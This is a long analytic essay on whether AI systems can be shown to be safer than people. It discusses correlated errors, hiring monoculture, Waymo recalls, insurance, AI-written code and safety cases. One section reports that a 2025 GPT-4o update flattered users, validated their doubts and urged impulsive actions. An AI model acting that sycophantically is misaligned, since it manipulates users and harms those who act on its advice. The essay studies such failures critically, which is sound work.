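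The harm that matters most to patients takes even longer to appear, because an adenoma usually takes years to become cancer. According to the 2026 review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that AI detection reduces cancer cases or deaths.

### A hundred errors or a million

Average rates mislead in a different way when harms are correlated, because the average can be right even though no single year comes close to it. If an AI system makes a million decisions a year and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, it will average 100 errors a year. If the errors are independent, the yearly total will nearly always be between 70 and 130.

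Suppose instead that all the decisions share one flaw, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of making every decision wrong. The expected number of errors is still 100, but the actual number is either zero or a million. Someone who watched this system for a century would have a 99 percent chance of seeing no errors.

Real systems lie somewhere between these extremes. Statisticians measure the effect of correlation with the design effect, the divisor that earlier examples applied to variants of the same medical case and to pupils in the same school:

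design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of uses in each group and r is how strongly the results within a group are correlated. With groups of 1,000 uses and a correlation of only 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.01 ≈ 11. A million observations then carry about as much information as 91,000 independent ones.

That is a tolerable loss, but the groups can be much larger in AI systems. If all million uses ran on the same version of a model, with the same correlation of 0.01, the design effect would be about 10,000, leaving the equivalent of 100 independent observations. More uses would barely help, since the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ r. A company that reports a billion conversations may therefore have much less evidence than a billion independent conversations would provide, particularly about flaws that every conversation shares.

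The correlation is hard to estimate in advance. A flaw that has never caused errors does not appear in the data, so the recorded errors may look independent until the flaw causes some.

### When every employer uses the same ranking

Correlation also affects who bears the errors. Suppose hiring software wrongly rejects 10 percent of suitable applicants, each of whom applies to 20 firms. If every firm's software makes independent mistakes, practically nobody is wrongly rejected by all 20. If the firms share one program that scores people the same way each time, 10 percent of suitable applicants are rejected by all 20, even though the error rate per application is unchanged.

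*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) describes a model in which the damage extends to employers. Two firms hire one person each, in random order, from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas a separate ranking might have corrected a mistake in the algorithm's.

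For example, suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 points to either firm. Each ranking method makes mistakes, and rankings with more pairs in the wrong order are less likely. The firms' own rankings put the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 percent. Each firm does better by adopting the algorithm, whatever the other does. But when both adopt it, the expected total value of the people they hire falls from 2.483 points to 2.472.

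The loss in this example is tiny, but losses of this kind can be larger. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2023) extended the analysis to many firms and found that independent evaluations can lead to much better hiring even when each evaluation is far less accurate. A trial that gave the algorithm to one firm would not detect this loss, because the algorithm would improve that firm's hiring.

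Raghavan has since argued that critics overstate the danger. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that a shared algorithm doesn't change the number of jobs. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people go without work whether or not the firms share an algorithm, although they may be different people. They also note that one algorithm could combine the judgements of many, which would restore the benefit of independent opinions, but they are unsure whether this is practical. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on how much worse hiring can become in a related model and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there.

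These replies are convincing about the number of people hired, but they depend on each firm filling a fixed number of posts. A lender that rejects everyone below a certain score has no fixed number of loans to make. If all lenders use the same faulty score, more people may go without a loan.

### Second opinions from similar models

Models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how much using a mix of them can reduce correlated harms. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, even when they came from different companies.

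Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably agree more than a third of the time too. The study doesn't include people, so we can't tell from the 60 percent figure whether models are more alike than human advisers.

Kim and colleagues also had models screen real CVs in a simulation where each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If the firms' preferences had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.75^20, or about 0.3 percent. Some of the applicants who got no interviews may have been unsuitable. When each firm instead had one post to fill, the applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better if all firms used the same model, because the favoured candidates received several offers and could choose.

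Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining mistakes still overlap. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right about 92 percent of the time on one test. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so by the design effect the three models count as

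3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4 independent judges

For someone asking two such models for advice, each wrong 8 percent of the time, the chance that both are wrong is

- if their errors are independent: 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64 percent
- with a correlation of 0.56: 0.0064 + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 ≈ 4.8 percent

A second opinion still helps, but much less than it seems to. Adding weaker models to a panel of three strong ones made the panel's errors more independent, but lowered the accuracy of its majority vote from 93.3 to 91.5 percent.

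Mistakes in the answer key could account for some of this correlation, because they would make several good models look wrong on the same questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in 15 small models estimating quantities. Removing the 5.5 percent of questions with suspect answers changed the shared error little. The correlation between models was about 0.65 on the more robust measures.

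*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a higher average correlation, 0.77, between the errors of three older models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. This figure warrants more caution because Spiro measured error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is either 0 or 1. Two forecasters who gave roughly 50 percent on every question would have almost perfectly correlated errors, because both errors would depend almost entirely on the outcome. The human figures also come from separate research, so the gap may partly reflect a difference in method.

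Shared mistakes also affect harm counts. If a company uses one AI model to flag harmful conversations and another to check the flags, both may miss the same cases. Hossain and colleagues found that up to 28 percent of their comparisons were statistically significant when they counted every model's vote as independent, but not once they allowed for shared errors.

### One update, 500 million users

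On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT when GPT‑4o became sycophantic, and OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that a single default personality could not suit all of them. A human adviser who became sycophantic over a weekend would affect a few dozen clients.

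An annual average would hardly register such an episode. If some kind of harmful reply became five times as common for three days and then returned to normal, the rate for the year would rise by only about 3 percent:

(362 × 1 + 3 × 5) ÷ 365 ≈ 1.03

Daily figures would show the spike if the company was already looking for that kind of reply. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who had tried the update seemed to like it. Their approval, like a thumbs up, is weak evidence of safety because people often enjoy being told they are right.

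The harm may also have lasted longer than the three days. If someone left a job or stopped a treatment on the model's advice, OpenAI would not have reversed that by restoring the old version.

### Robotaxis share their software too

Crashes by Waymo's cars can be correlated because the cars share software, even though most car crashes involve only one or two vehicles and seem independent. In December 2023, a Waymo in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an awkward angle. A few minutes later, a second Waymo hit the same pickup. The software had misjudged how the towed truck would move, and in February 2024 Waymo recalled the software in 444 cars. A software recall usually means that the company sends the cars an update and reports it to the federal regulator.

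In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars because the cars could drive past school buses that had stopped for children. The crash rate can miss a shared flaw like this, since a car that passes a stopped bus without hitting anyone adds miles to the rate but no crash.

The clearest case came on December 20, 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) describes Waymos stopped at dark traffic lights, some in the middle of an intersection, where other cars had to swerve around them. Waymo halted service until the next day, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

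Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that they handled 7,000 such signals successfully. But the cars sometimes sent the company a request to confirm the safest choice, and during the power cut so many did so at once that the replies were delayed.

Suppose 10 staff can each answer one request every 30 seconds. That is more than enough if one car in the city sends a request every few minutes. If 300 cars send requests at once, the last one waits 15 minutes and may block a junction the whole time. Staffing for the average number of requests would fail on the day the city most needed clear roads.

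Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the number of dark traffic lights. That is plausible, since human drivers also struggle at dark junctions, but it does not explain why the robotaxis had to leave the streets while human drivers kept driving.

Such failures would have to be far worse to reverse the comparison on injuries. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over their 271.3 million miles, but they had about 183. A single fleet-wide failure would need to cause about 840 more to close that gap, or more than one for every four cars in the school bus recall. A power cut is very unlikely to cause that many, but a seriously flawed update or an attacker who gained control of the fleet might. Millions of uneventful miles are little evidence of how likely either is.

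### Why insurers want independent losses

Insurers have to price this kind of risk. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1 percent chance of a $100,000 claim in a year. A premium of $1,000 covers the average loss, leaving aside costs and profit. The results depend on how the claims are related:

| How the claims are related | Average claims per year | Typical swing | What the insurer faces |
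|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100 | about 10 | Nearly every year costs $7–13 million |
| Correlation of 0.01 | 100 | about 100 | Some years cost several times the premiums |
| One shared flaw | 100 | about 1,000 | Usually nothing, but a 1 percent chance of $1 billion |

The typical swing is the standard deviation. In the last case, the insurer collects $10 million a year and would need 100 years of premiums to pay for one bad year. Selling more policies makes this worse because each one adds to the same possible loss.

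The risk of correlated losses helps explain why some insurers want to avoid covering AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to any actual or alleged use of AI, while AIG said it had no plans to apply its exclusions at that time. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not a failure that caused 10,000 losses at once. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

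These exclusions don't show that AI is more harmful than the work it replaces. An insurer could accept a higher average rate of harm by charging more. It has much more difficulty covering a loss that could hit all its customers at once and whose probability it can't estimate from past losses.

The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover for chatbot errors through insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla's policy pays when a system's performance falls below its initial level, for instance if a chatbot that gave correct information 95 percent of the time drops to 85 percent. This requires a measured error rate for each product, which most buyers of AI don't have. But if several customers' chatbots run on the same underlying model, one bad update could make them all less accurate in the same week. A cap on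 each payout protects the insurer from ruin, but customers bear any losses above the cap.

### One fix for everyone

A correction to a centrally controlled system can reach every user as quickly as a mistake, whereas no regulator could retrain every human driver in a city that quickly. OpenAI started to withdraw its update within three days. After the power cut, Waymo began giving its whole fleet information about regional outages so that the cars could cross dark junctions more decisively, according to Autonomous Vehicle International.

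A single system may also be easier to inspect. Hedden and Raghavan argue that when all firms use one hiring algorithm, investigators can trace discrimination to its rankings. With 90 different algorithms, discrimination could arise from how they interact, and nobody would know which one to correct.

Both advantages depend on someone noticing the flaw and on the correction working. Austin's school district said that Waymos illegally passed its buses five more times after the company updated its software to prevent this. If a harm takes five years to appear, even a perfect fix would come too late for everyone who used the system in the meantime.

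People make correlated mistakes as well. For decades, many doctors advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, which turned out to increase the risk of cot death. There were thousands of these doctors, but they had learned from the same books and from each other. AI models may have picked up some of their shared errors from us. Spiro compared average errors across five subjects, such as technology and health, and found that the errors of human forecasters before ChatGPT followed a pattern similar to the models' (a correlation of 0.87). With only five subjects, this is suggestive at best.

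So the fair comparison is between two correlated systems, and the number of patients who share a doctor or model matters as much as the correlation. If each doctor sees 1,000 patients, and results for the same doctor's patients have a correlation of 0.01, a million consultations provide about as much information as 91,000 independent ones. With the same correlation, a million consultations with one model provide about as much as 100. Doctors also share training, which would lower the 91,000, but they would have to be remarkably alike to lower it to 100.

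Companies can keep the groups smaller by releasing an update to 1 percent of users first. This limits the damage from a flaw that appears within days, and the users still on the old version serve as a comparison group. It offers little protection against slow harms unless the company waits for them to appear, and few companies would hold back a new model for five years.

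## Where the views part, and how claims of being safer than humans fare

Researchers disagree about whether anyone can count a harm in real-world use, what to compare the AI with, how much rare disasters should matter, and whether to trust figures that only the developer holds. Anyone who claims that an AI system is safer than people takes a position on all four questions, knowingly or not.

### What the disagreements are about

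Mengesha and colleagues think analysts can track some harms per use from public data, while Smuha argues that damage to equality or democracy is more than the sum of individual cases. Their views are closer than they seem, because Mengesha and colleagues accept that incident reports can't capture very private or very widespread harms, such as sexual deepfakes, and recommend population surveys and company data for these. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, concedes that its method favours sudden, legally visible events. It probably under-counts dependence on chatbots, which builds up slowly and rarely produces an event to report. Counting harms per use therefore makes sense when an observer could recognise the harm in a single conversation or task. Otherwise, researchers have to study whole populations.

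People choose different comparators partly because they face different decisions. Waymo compares its cars with all local drivers to learn how the cars change the status quo. But when it tests how well its software avoids collisions, it uses a stricter standard, a model of a sober driver who is watching the danger. In medicine, Wu and colleagues ask what would happen if the patient got no advice, while critics of chatbots implicitly compare them with a doctor. Data on what users would otherwise have done could settle much of this argument, but researchers have little such data.

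People can be optimistic about average outcomes and still worry about the worst cases. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by insurers and AI researchers, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) find that incidents have grown much more slowly than use. They also think the worst incidents are becoming more severe, from a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful death suits in 2025. Three companies' models account for over 80 percent of deployments, so a single defect could cause losses for many customers.

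Suppose people doing some kind of work cause 1,000 deaths a year, and AI doing the same work would cause 500 in a normal year. If AI also brought a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that killed 100,000 people, it would cause an average of 1,500 deaths a year. Yet there would be about a 90 percent chance that no such accident happened in ten years, and during that time AI would look twice as safe as people. Better records of ordinary years would not resolve this disagreement, because it depends on the probability of an accident that hasn't happened.

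The dispute over company figures reflects what *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes as a tension between access and independence. The developer usually has the best data on exposure and failures, but it also has an interest in the result. Koopman's distrust of company figures has some basis, since Cruise withheld information about a crash. However, the insurers' institute largely confirmed Waymo's result on injuries, using Waymo's mileage. Excluding developers' data would leave most AI systems with no denominator. Lin and colleagues instead recommend outside audits, controlled access to data and independent replication.

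### The evaluation contract

In a September 2026 paper, Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators agree to an "evaluation contract" before they use operational data to compare an AI system with anything else. The contract is a written statement of what the comparison assumes, not a legal agreement or a new metric. It is meant to stop people from using accurate data to answer a question the data can't answer.

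California's motor vehicle department describes disengagement reports as records of each company's own testing, not as comparisons between companies. A company that tests on difficult streets may record more disengagements than one that tests on easy streets, even if its software is better.

Under the contract, evaluators state the claim first and then decide what evidence it needs, whereas evaluations often start with the available data and look for a claim. The first six questions below follow the elements that Lin and colleagues list. The last two cover time horizon and correlation, which they hardly discuss.

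| Element | Question |
|---|---|
| Capability | What exactly is the system supposed to do safely, and does it do it alone? |
| Outcome | Which events count as harm, and who decides? |
| Exposure | What is the count of harms divided by? |
| Domain | Which users, places and conditions do the data cover? |
| Data source | Who recorded the events, and what could they have missed? |
| Comparator | Which people, or what absence of help, would the AI replace? |
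| Time horizon | Did anyone keep watching for as long as the harm takes to appear? |
| Correlation | Could one flaw harm many users at once? |

Lin and colleagues developed the contract from driving and leave open how well it would work in other fields. It also doesn't specify how good each answer has to be. It is mainly useful for finding what a claim leaves out.

Lin and colleagues also want companies to plan their record-keeping before they release a system. If a hospital never records when its software is running, nobody can reconstruct the denominator after patients are harmed.

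### Waymo and the 841 people

On its data page, Waymo claims its cars are "safer than the overall human driver population in the same geographical areas." This claim does well on the list because Waymo defines the outcomes, publishes the miles and uses a local human baseline. The evidence supports saying that, on ordinary streets in five metropolitan areas, its cars had far fewer injury crashes per mile than the average human driver. The evidence is weaker on deaths and can't show how likely a flaw is to affect the whole fleet at once.

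In a post on September 24, 2026, Waymo went further. It called the data "unequivocal" and said that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. A footnote explains that Waymo estimated 841 fewer injury crashes and assumed at least one injured person in each. One person per crash is a cautious assumption, but the 841 crashes are a best estimate, not a minimum. The number depends on what the human drivers would have done:

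| Assumption | Crashes expected of people | Waymo's crashes | Crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's own | 1,024 | 183 | 841 |
| No correction for unreported injuries | 696 | 183 | 513 |
| Each ride replaced a private car trip | 533 | 183 | 350 |
| Both changes | 363 | 183 | 180 |

The third row uses the earlier figure of 1.92 robotaxi miles for each passenger mile, which comes from a single quarter in California. The second row is probably too low, since people don't report every injury. Every row still shows a benefit, but Waymo should say "about 841 crashes" and add that this assumes each robotaxi mile replaced a mile of average human driving.

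### Second cousins and doctors

Robert Wachter compared AI with untrained help when he said chatbot advice is better than "what you would get from your second cousin." The Oxford trial doesn't support his claim, because people with chatbots did no better than those using their usual methods, though people with newer models might do better.

The stronger claim that medical AI is as safe as a doctor has less support. The comparison with American generalists on written cases did not report the physicians' rate of severe errors, and the Nairobi trial tested clinicians who used an AI tool, not the tool alone.

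Anyone who claims that two kinds of care are equally safe also has to choose a margin, the largest increase in harm they would still count as "equal." The adjusted result in Nairobi was compatible with odds of treatment failure up to 8 percent higher with the tool. Since treatment failed for about 2 percent of patients, an increase of that size would mean roughly one extra failure for every 600 patients. The tool would have passed a test with a 10 percent margin but not a 5 percent margin.

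Reporting "no significant difference" avoids this choice but can be badly misleading. A trial with 50 patients would probably have too few failures to show a significant difference between a good tool and a dangerous one.

The Nairobi evidence supports only the claim that clinicians there could use this tool without a large increase in treatment failures over 14 days. None of these studies shows that a chatbot is as safe as a doctor for patients who use it alone.

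### Do models hallucinate less than people?

In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company's latest models "probably hallucinate less than humans, but they hallucinate in more surprising ways," as quoted by Benzinga. A model hallucinates when it presents something false as fact. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) reports that Amodei made the claim at two events and limited it to well-defined factual settings.

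That limit partly answers the question about domain, but the remark leaves most of the others open. People misremember, guess, exaggerate and lie, and a researcher would have to decide which of these count as hallucinations. The human in the comparison could be a stranger answering from memory or a librarian with a reference book. People can also say they don't know, so a fair test would let both sides decline to answer and report how often each did.

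The choice of exposure unit could reverse the result. Suppose a model gets 5 percent of its factual statements wrong and a person gets 10 percent wrong, but the model makes 40 statements in a conversation and the person makes 10. The model then makes half as many errors per statement but twice as many per conversation.

How surprising a model's errors are, the point Amodei raises, may matter more for safety than how many it makes. If a person makes 10 mistakes and listeners catch 8, 2 get through. If a model makes only 5 but listeners catch just 1 because the others are so unexpected, 4 get through. A model may also repeat a mistake to everyone who asks the same question, whereas different people are more likely to make different mistakes.

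The remark is a reasonable guess about short factual questions. To test it, researchers would need to give the same questions to a named model and a defined group of people, and have the same graders check both sets of answers.

### AI-written code that people undo less often

The best recent evidence on AI-written code comes from Google researchers studying code at the company. In *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026) report that AI-written code had "a consistently lower revert rate than human-written code." Programmers revert a change when they undo it after it has joined the shared code. Over the year to April 2026, the revert rate for AI-written changes was typically about 0.9 times the human rate.

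Reverts are only one outcome, and AI-written changes did worse on others. They more often failed to build, which means that the automated system couldn't turn them into a working program. Reviewers also raised more objections that the author had to resolve before submitting the code. The comparison depends heavily on the denominator, because the median AI-written change had 89 lines and the median human one had 33:

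| Outcome | AI rate ÷ human rate, per change | Rough ratio per line |
|---|---|---|
| Reverts | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| Build failures | 1.3 | 0.48 |
| Objections that block submission | 1.9 | 0.71 |

Measured per change, AI looks worse than people on two of the three outcomes, but measured per line, it looks better on all three. Lines are a poor unit because using more of them to do the same job makes the per-line results look better. Tran and colleagues found that AI-written code used about twice as many loops and called ready-made library functions less often, so it may have needed more lines to do the same job.

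The low revert rate also reflects the work of reviewers and automated tests. Like Tesla's Autopilot figures, it measures the AI and its human supervisors together. A company that accepted AI-written code with less review could get a very different result.

Evidence from public code points in a similar direction but varies by tool. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, compared revert rates for three coding agents with those for human programmers:

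| Agent | Agent's changes reverted | Human changes reverted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% |

The human rate ranges from 0.90 to 1.6 percent, a much larger difference than the 10 percent gap at Google. Claude Code would look worse than humans instead of better if we compared it with the people in the Aider row.

Other studies use later bug fixes as the outcome. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that agents' pull requests were slightly less likely than people's to contain changes that later led to bugs. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), programmers at one company were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the week after an AI-written pull request than after others. They were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so the increase in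 bug fixes seems to reflect a busier week in general rather than worse code. After accounting for that, the study estimates the increase at 0.3 points, which could easily be chance.

Some faults take longer to matter. Liu (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, tracked problems that AI assistants introduced into public code and found that 22.7 percent were still there in the latest version. Without the same figure for human programmers, we can't tell whether that is high. At Google, the computing power used by functions written mostly by AI grew more than that used by human-written ones and ended up about 5 percent higher relative to its starting level. A revert rate misses increases like this because nobody would revert a change for being slightly slow.

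Most records also omit mistakes that programmers fix before submitting their code. *Between the Commits* (2026) used session transcripts to find such mistakes in a project written entirely by AI. About 4 percent of code-writing steps had an error in the program, and nearly 8 percent had one in the tests. The authors know of no comparable figure for people, because standard records begin only when a programmer submits the code.

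People can even disagree about whether AI caused a failure. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* describes a dispute over an interruption to Amazon's cloud service, which Amazon blamed on "user error," specifically badly configured access controls, rather than AI. If a person gives an AI agent too much access and the agent breaks something, one analyst could count the failure against the AI and another against the person. In a separate case, Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon said only one of the incidents discussed at an internal meeting was related to AI and none involved AI-written code.

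Tran and colleagues' evidence indicates that, at one company with strict review, people undid AI-written C++ changes about 10 percent less often than human-written ones. It doesn't show that AI writes safer code than people given the same task, because AI may have received easier work.

### More incidents don't show more danger

A rising count of incidents does not prove that AI is becoming more dangerous, or that it is more dangerous than people. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index, which recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and takes such rising counts as a sign that deployment is moving faster than efforts to make AI safe. That may be true, but the counts could rise just as much while AI became much safer per use, if use grew fast enough.

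Trout and colleagues built an index of AI use from user numbers, messages, computing volume and business spending. The index rose about 19-fold between 2023 and 2025. If harm per use and the share of harms reported had stayed the same, incidents would have risen from 149 to about 2,900. The actual count was 362.

Their own index of incidents, which combines database entries, lawsuits and company enforcement figures, rose less than fourfold. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80 percent:

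3.77 ÷ 19.26 ≈ 0.20

This is not strong evidence that AI became safer either. The incident index mixes actual harms with misuse that companies prevented, and a company that looks harder will find more misuse. Trout and colleagues also suspect that growing under-reporting strongly affects the database entries. If the share of harms recorded had fallen to a fifth of its 2023 level, harm per use would not have fallen.

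The choice of denominator also matters. The fall ranges from 69 to 89 percent depending on which data source is left out. Trout and colleagues found that the ratio of OpenAI's moderation figures to the number of ChatGPT messages fell by only about 12 percent between 2024 and 2025.

Counts can also rise because people switch tools. *The Watchtower Imperative* cites an 89 percent yearly increase in attacks by adversaries who use AI. If criminals carry out 1,000 attacks in each of two years, and the number involving AI rises from 100 to 189, AI may have changed how they attack without adding any victims. This is why Mengesha and colleagues say a full analysis should subtract the harm that would have happened anyway.

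Even a perfectly measured trend in harm per use would not show whether AI is more dangerous than people, because it has no human baseline. Incident counts are still useful for other purposes. A single well-documented case proves that a failure is possible, and hospitals have to treat every injured patient even if the rate is falling.

### Who should have to prove it

Anyone who claims that AI is safer or more dangerous than people should have to support that claim. Deciding whether to allow a system is a different problem, because a government or hospital often has to act before anyone has proof.

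There is a good case for putting most of the burden on developers, because they have the logs and can usually supply the denominator far more easily than anyone else. Other people may also bear the risk without having agreed to it, as pedestrians do when a company puts robotaxis on their streets. McGregor points out that harm records can become evidence in lawsuits. That explains why companies withhold figures, but it doesn't justify assuming the missing figures are good.

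However, demanding full proof before release would be too strict. As Kalra and Paddock showed for driving, some harms are so rare that only large-scale use can reveal their rate. Delay can also lead to deaths and injuries. At Waymo's published rates, human drivers would have about 310 more injury crashes than its cars over every 100 million miles.

A gradual release can limit the harm done while developers gather evidence. Suppose people cause a serious harm once in 100,000 uses, and a new AI system is ten times as dangerous, though its developer doesn't know this. If the developer allowed 30,000 uses and checked them all, it would have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one serious harm, and the average number would be about three. If it instead released the system to a million people at once and each used it one time, there would be about 100 serious harms.

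By the rule of three, it would take 300,000 uses without harm to show that the system is as safe as people, so 30,000 would not be enough. The developer should therefore have to produce stronger evidence as use expands, and regulators should be ready to stop the expansion if the developer doesn't. Like staged software updates, staged expansion works poorly for delayed harms, and it can miss flaws that only a rare event exposes.

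The standard also applies to people who want to keep AI out. They should consider what a patient without a chatbot will do instead. But a developer that withholds usage figures has a weak case for the benefit of the doubt, because it could remove much of the doubt by publishing them.

### What safety cases can and can't replace

Developers can also use a safety case to argue that a system is safe before they have a record of its use. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular purpose. Waymo uses one to decide whether its software is ready for the road. Waymo says its crash statistics help to check afterwards whether the safety case was sound, but do not establish what is "safe enough."

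Acceptable safety is a different standard from being safer than people. A robotaxi could have fewer crashes than human drivers and still be unacceptable because it drives past stopped school buses. A new medical device could be acceptable even if there is no human baseline to compare it with, since nobody has done the same work by hand.

Safety cases are most useful where rates provide the least evidence. An engineer can examine what would happen if every traffic light in a city failed, without waiting for it to happen. The safety case could then require that the cars cross junctions where the lights are out without asking staff for help, and that the company limit how many cars receive an update at once. A record of crashes per mile might not show that either precaution was necessary.

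A safety case is only as good as its assumptions. Waymo says its cars undergo a formal safety review before deployment, but they still blocked junctions during the San Francisco power cut. People who write a safety case usually want the system to pass, so independent reviewers should look for failures the case omits.

Suppose a company argues that its chatbot drafts a dangerous answer in 1 in 10,000 conversations and that a separate filter catches 99 percent of these. If both figures hold in ordinary use, a dangerous answer reaches the user in one conversation in a million. But the company may have tested the filter on obvious examples, while the chatbot's real mistakes are subtle. If the filter catches only half of those, the rate is 1 in 20,000, or 50 times as high.

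Records of real use can reveal that error. The safety case predicts 0.1 dangerous answers in 100,000 randomly chosen conversations, so reviewers would probably find none. If the filter catches only half, they should find about five.
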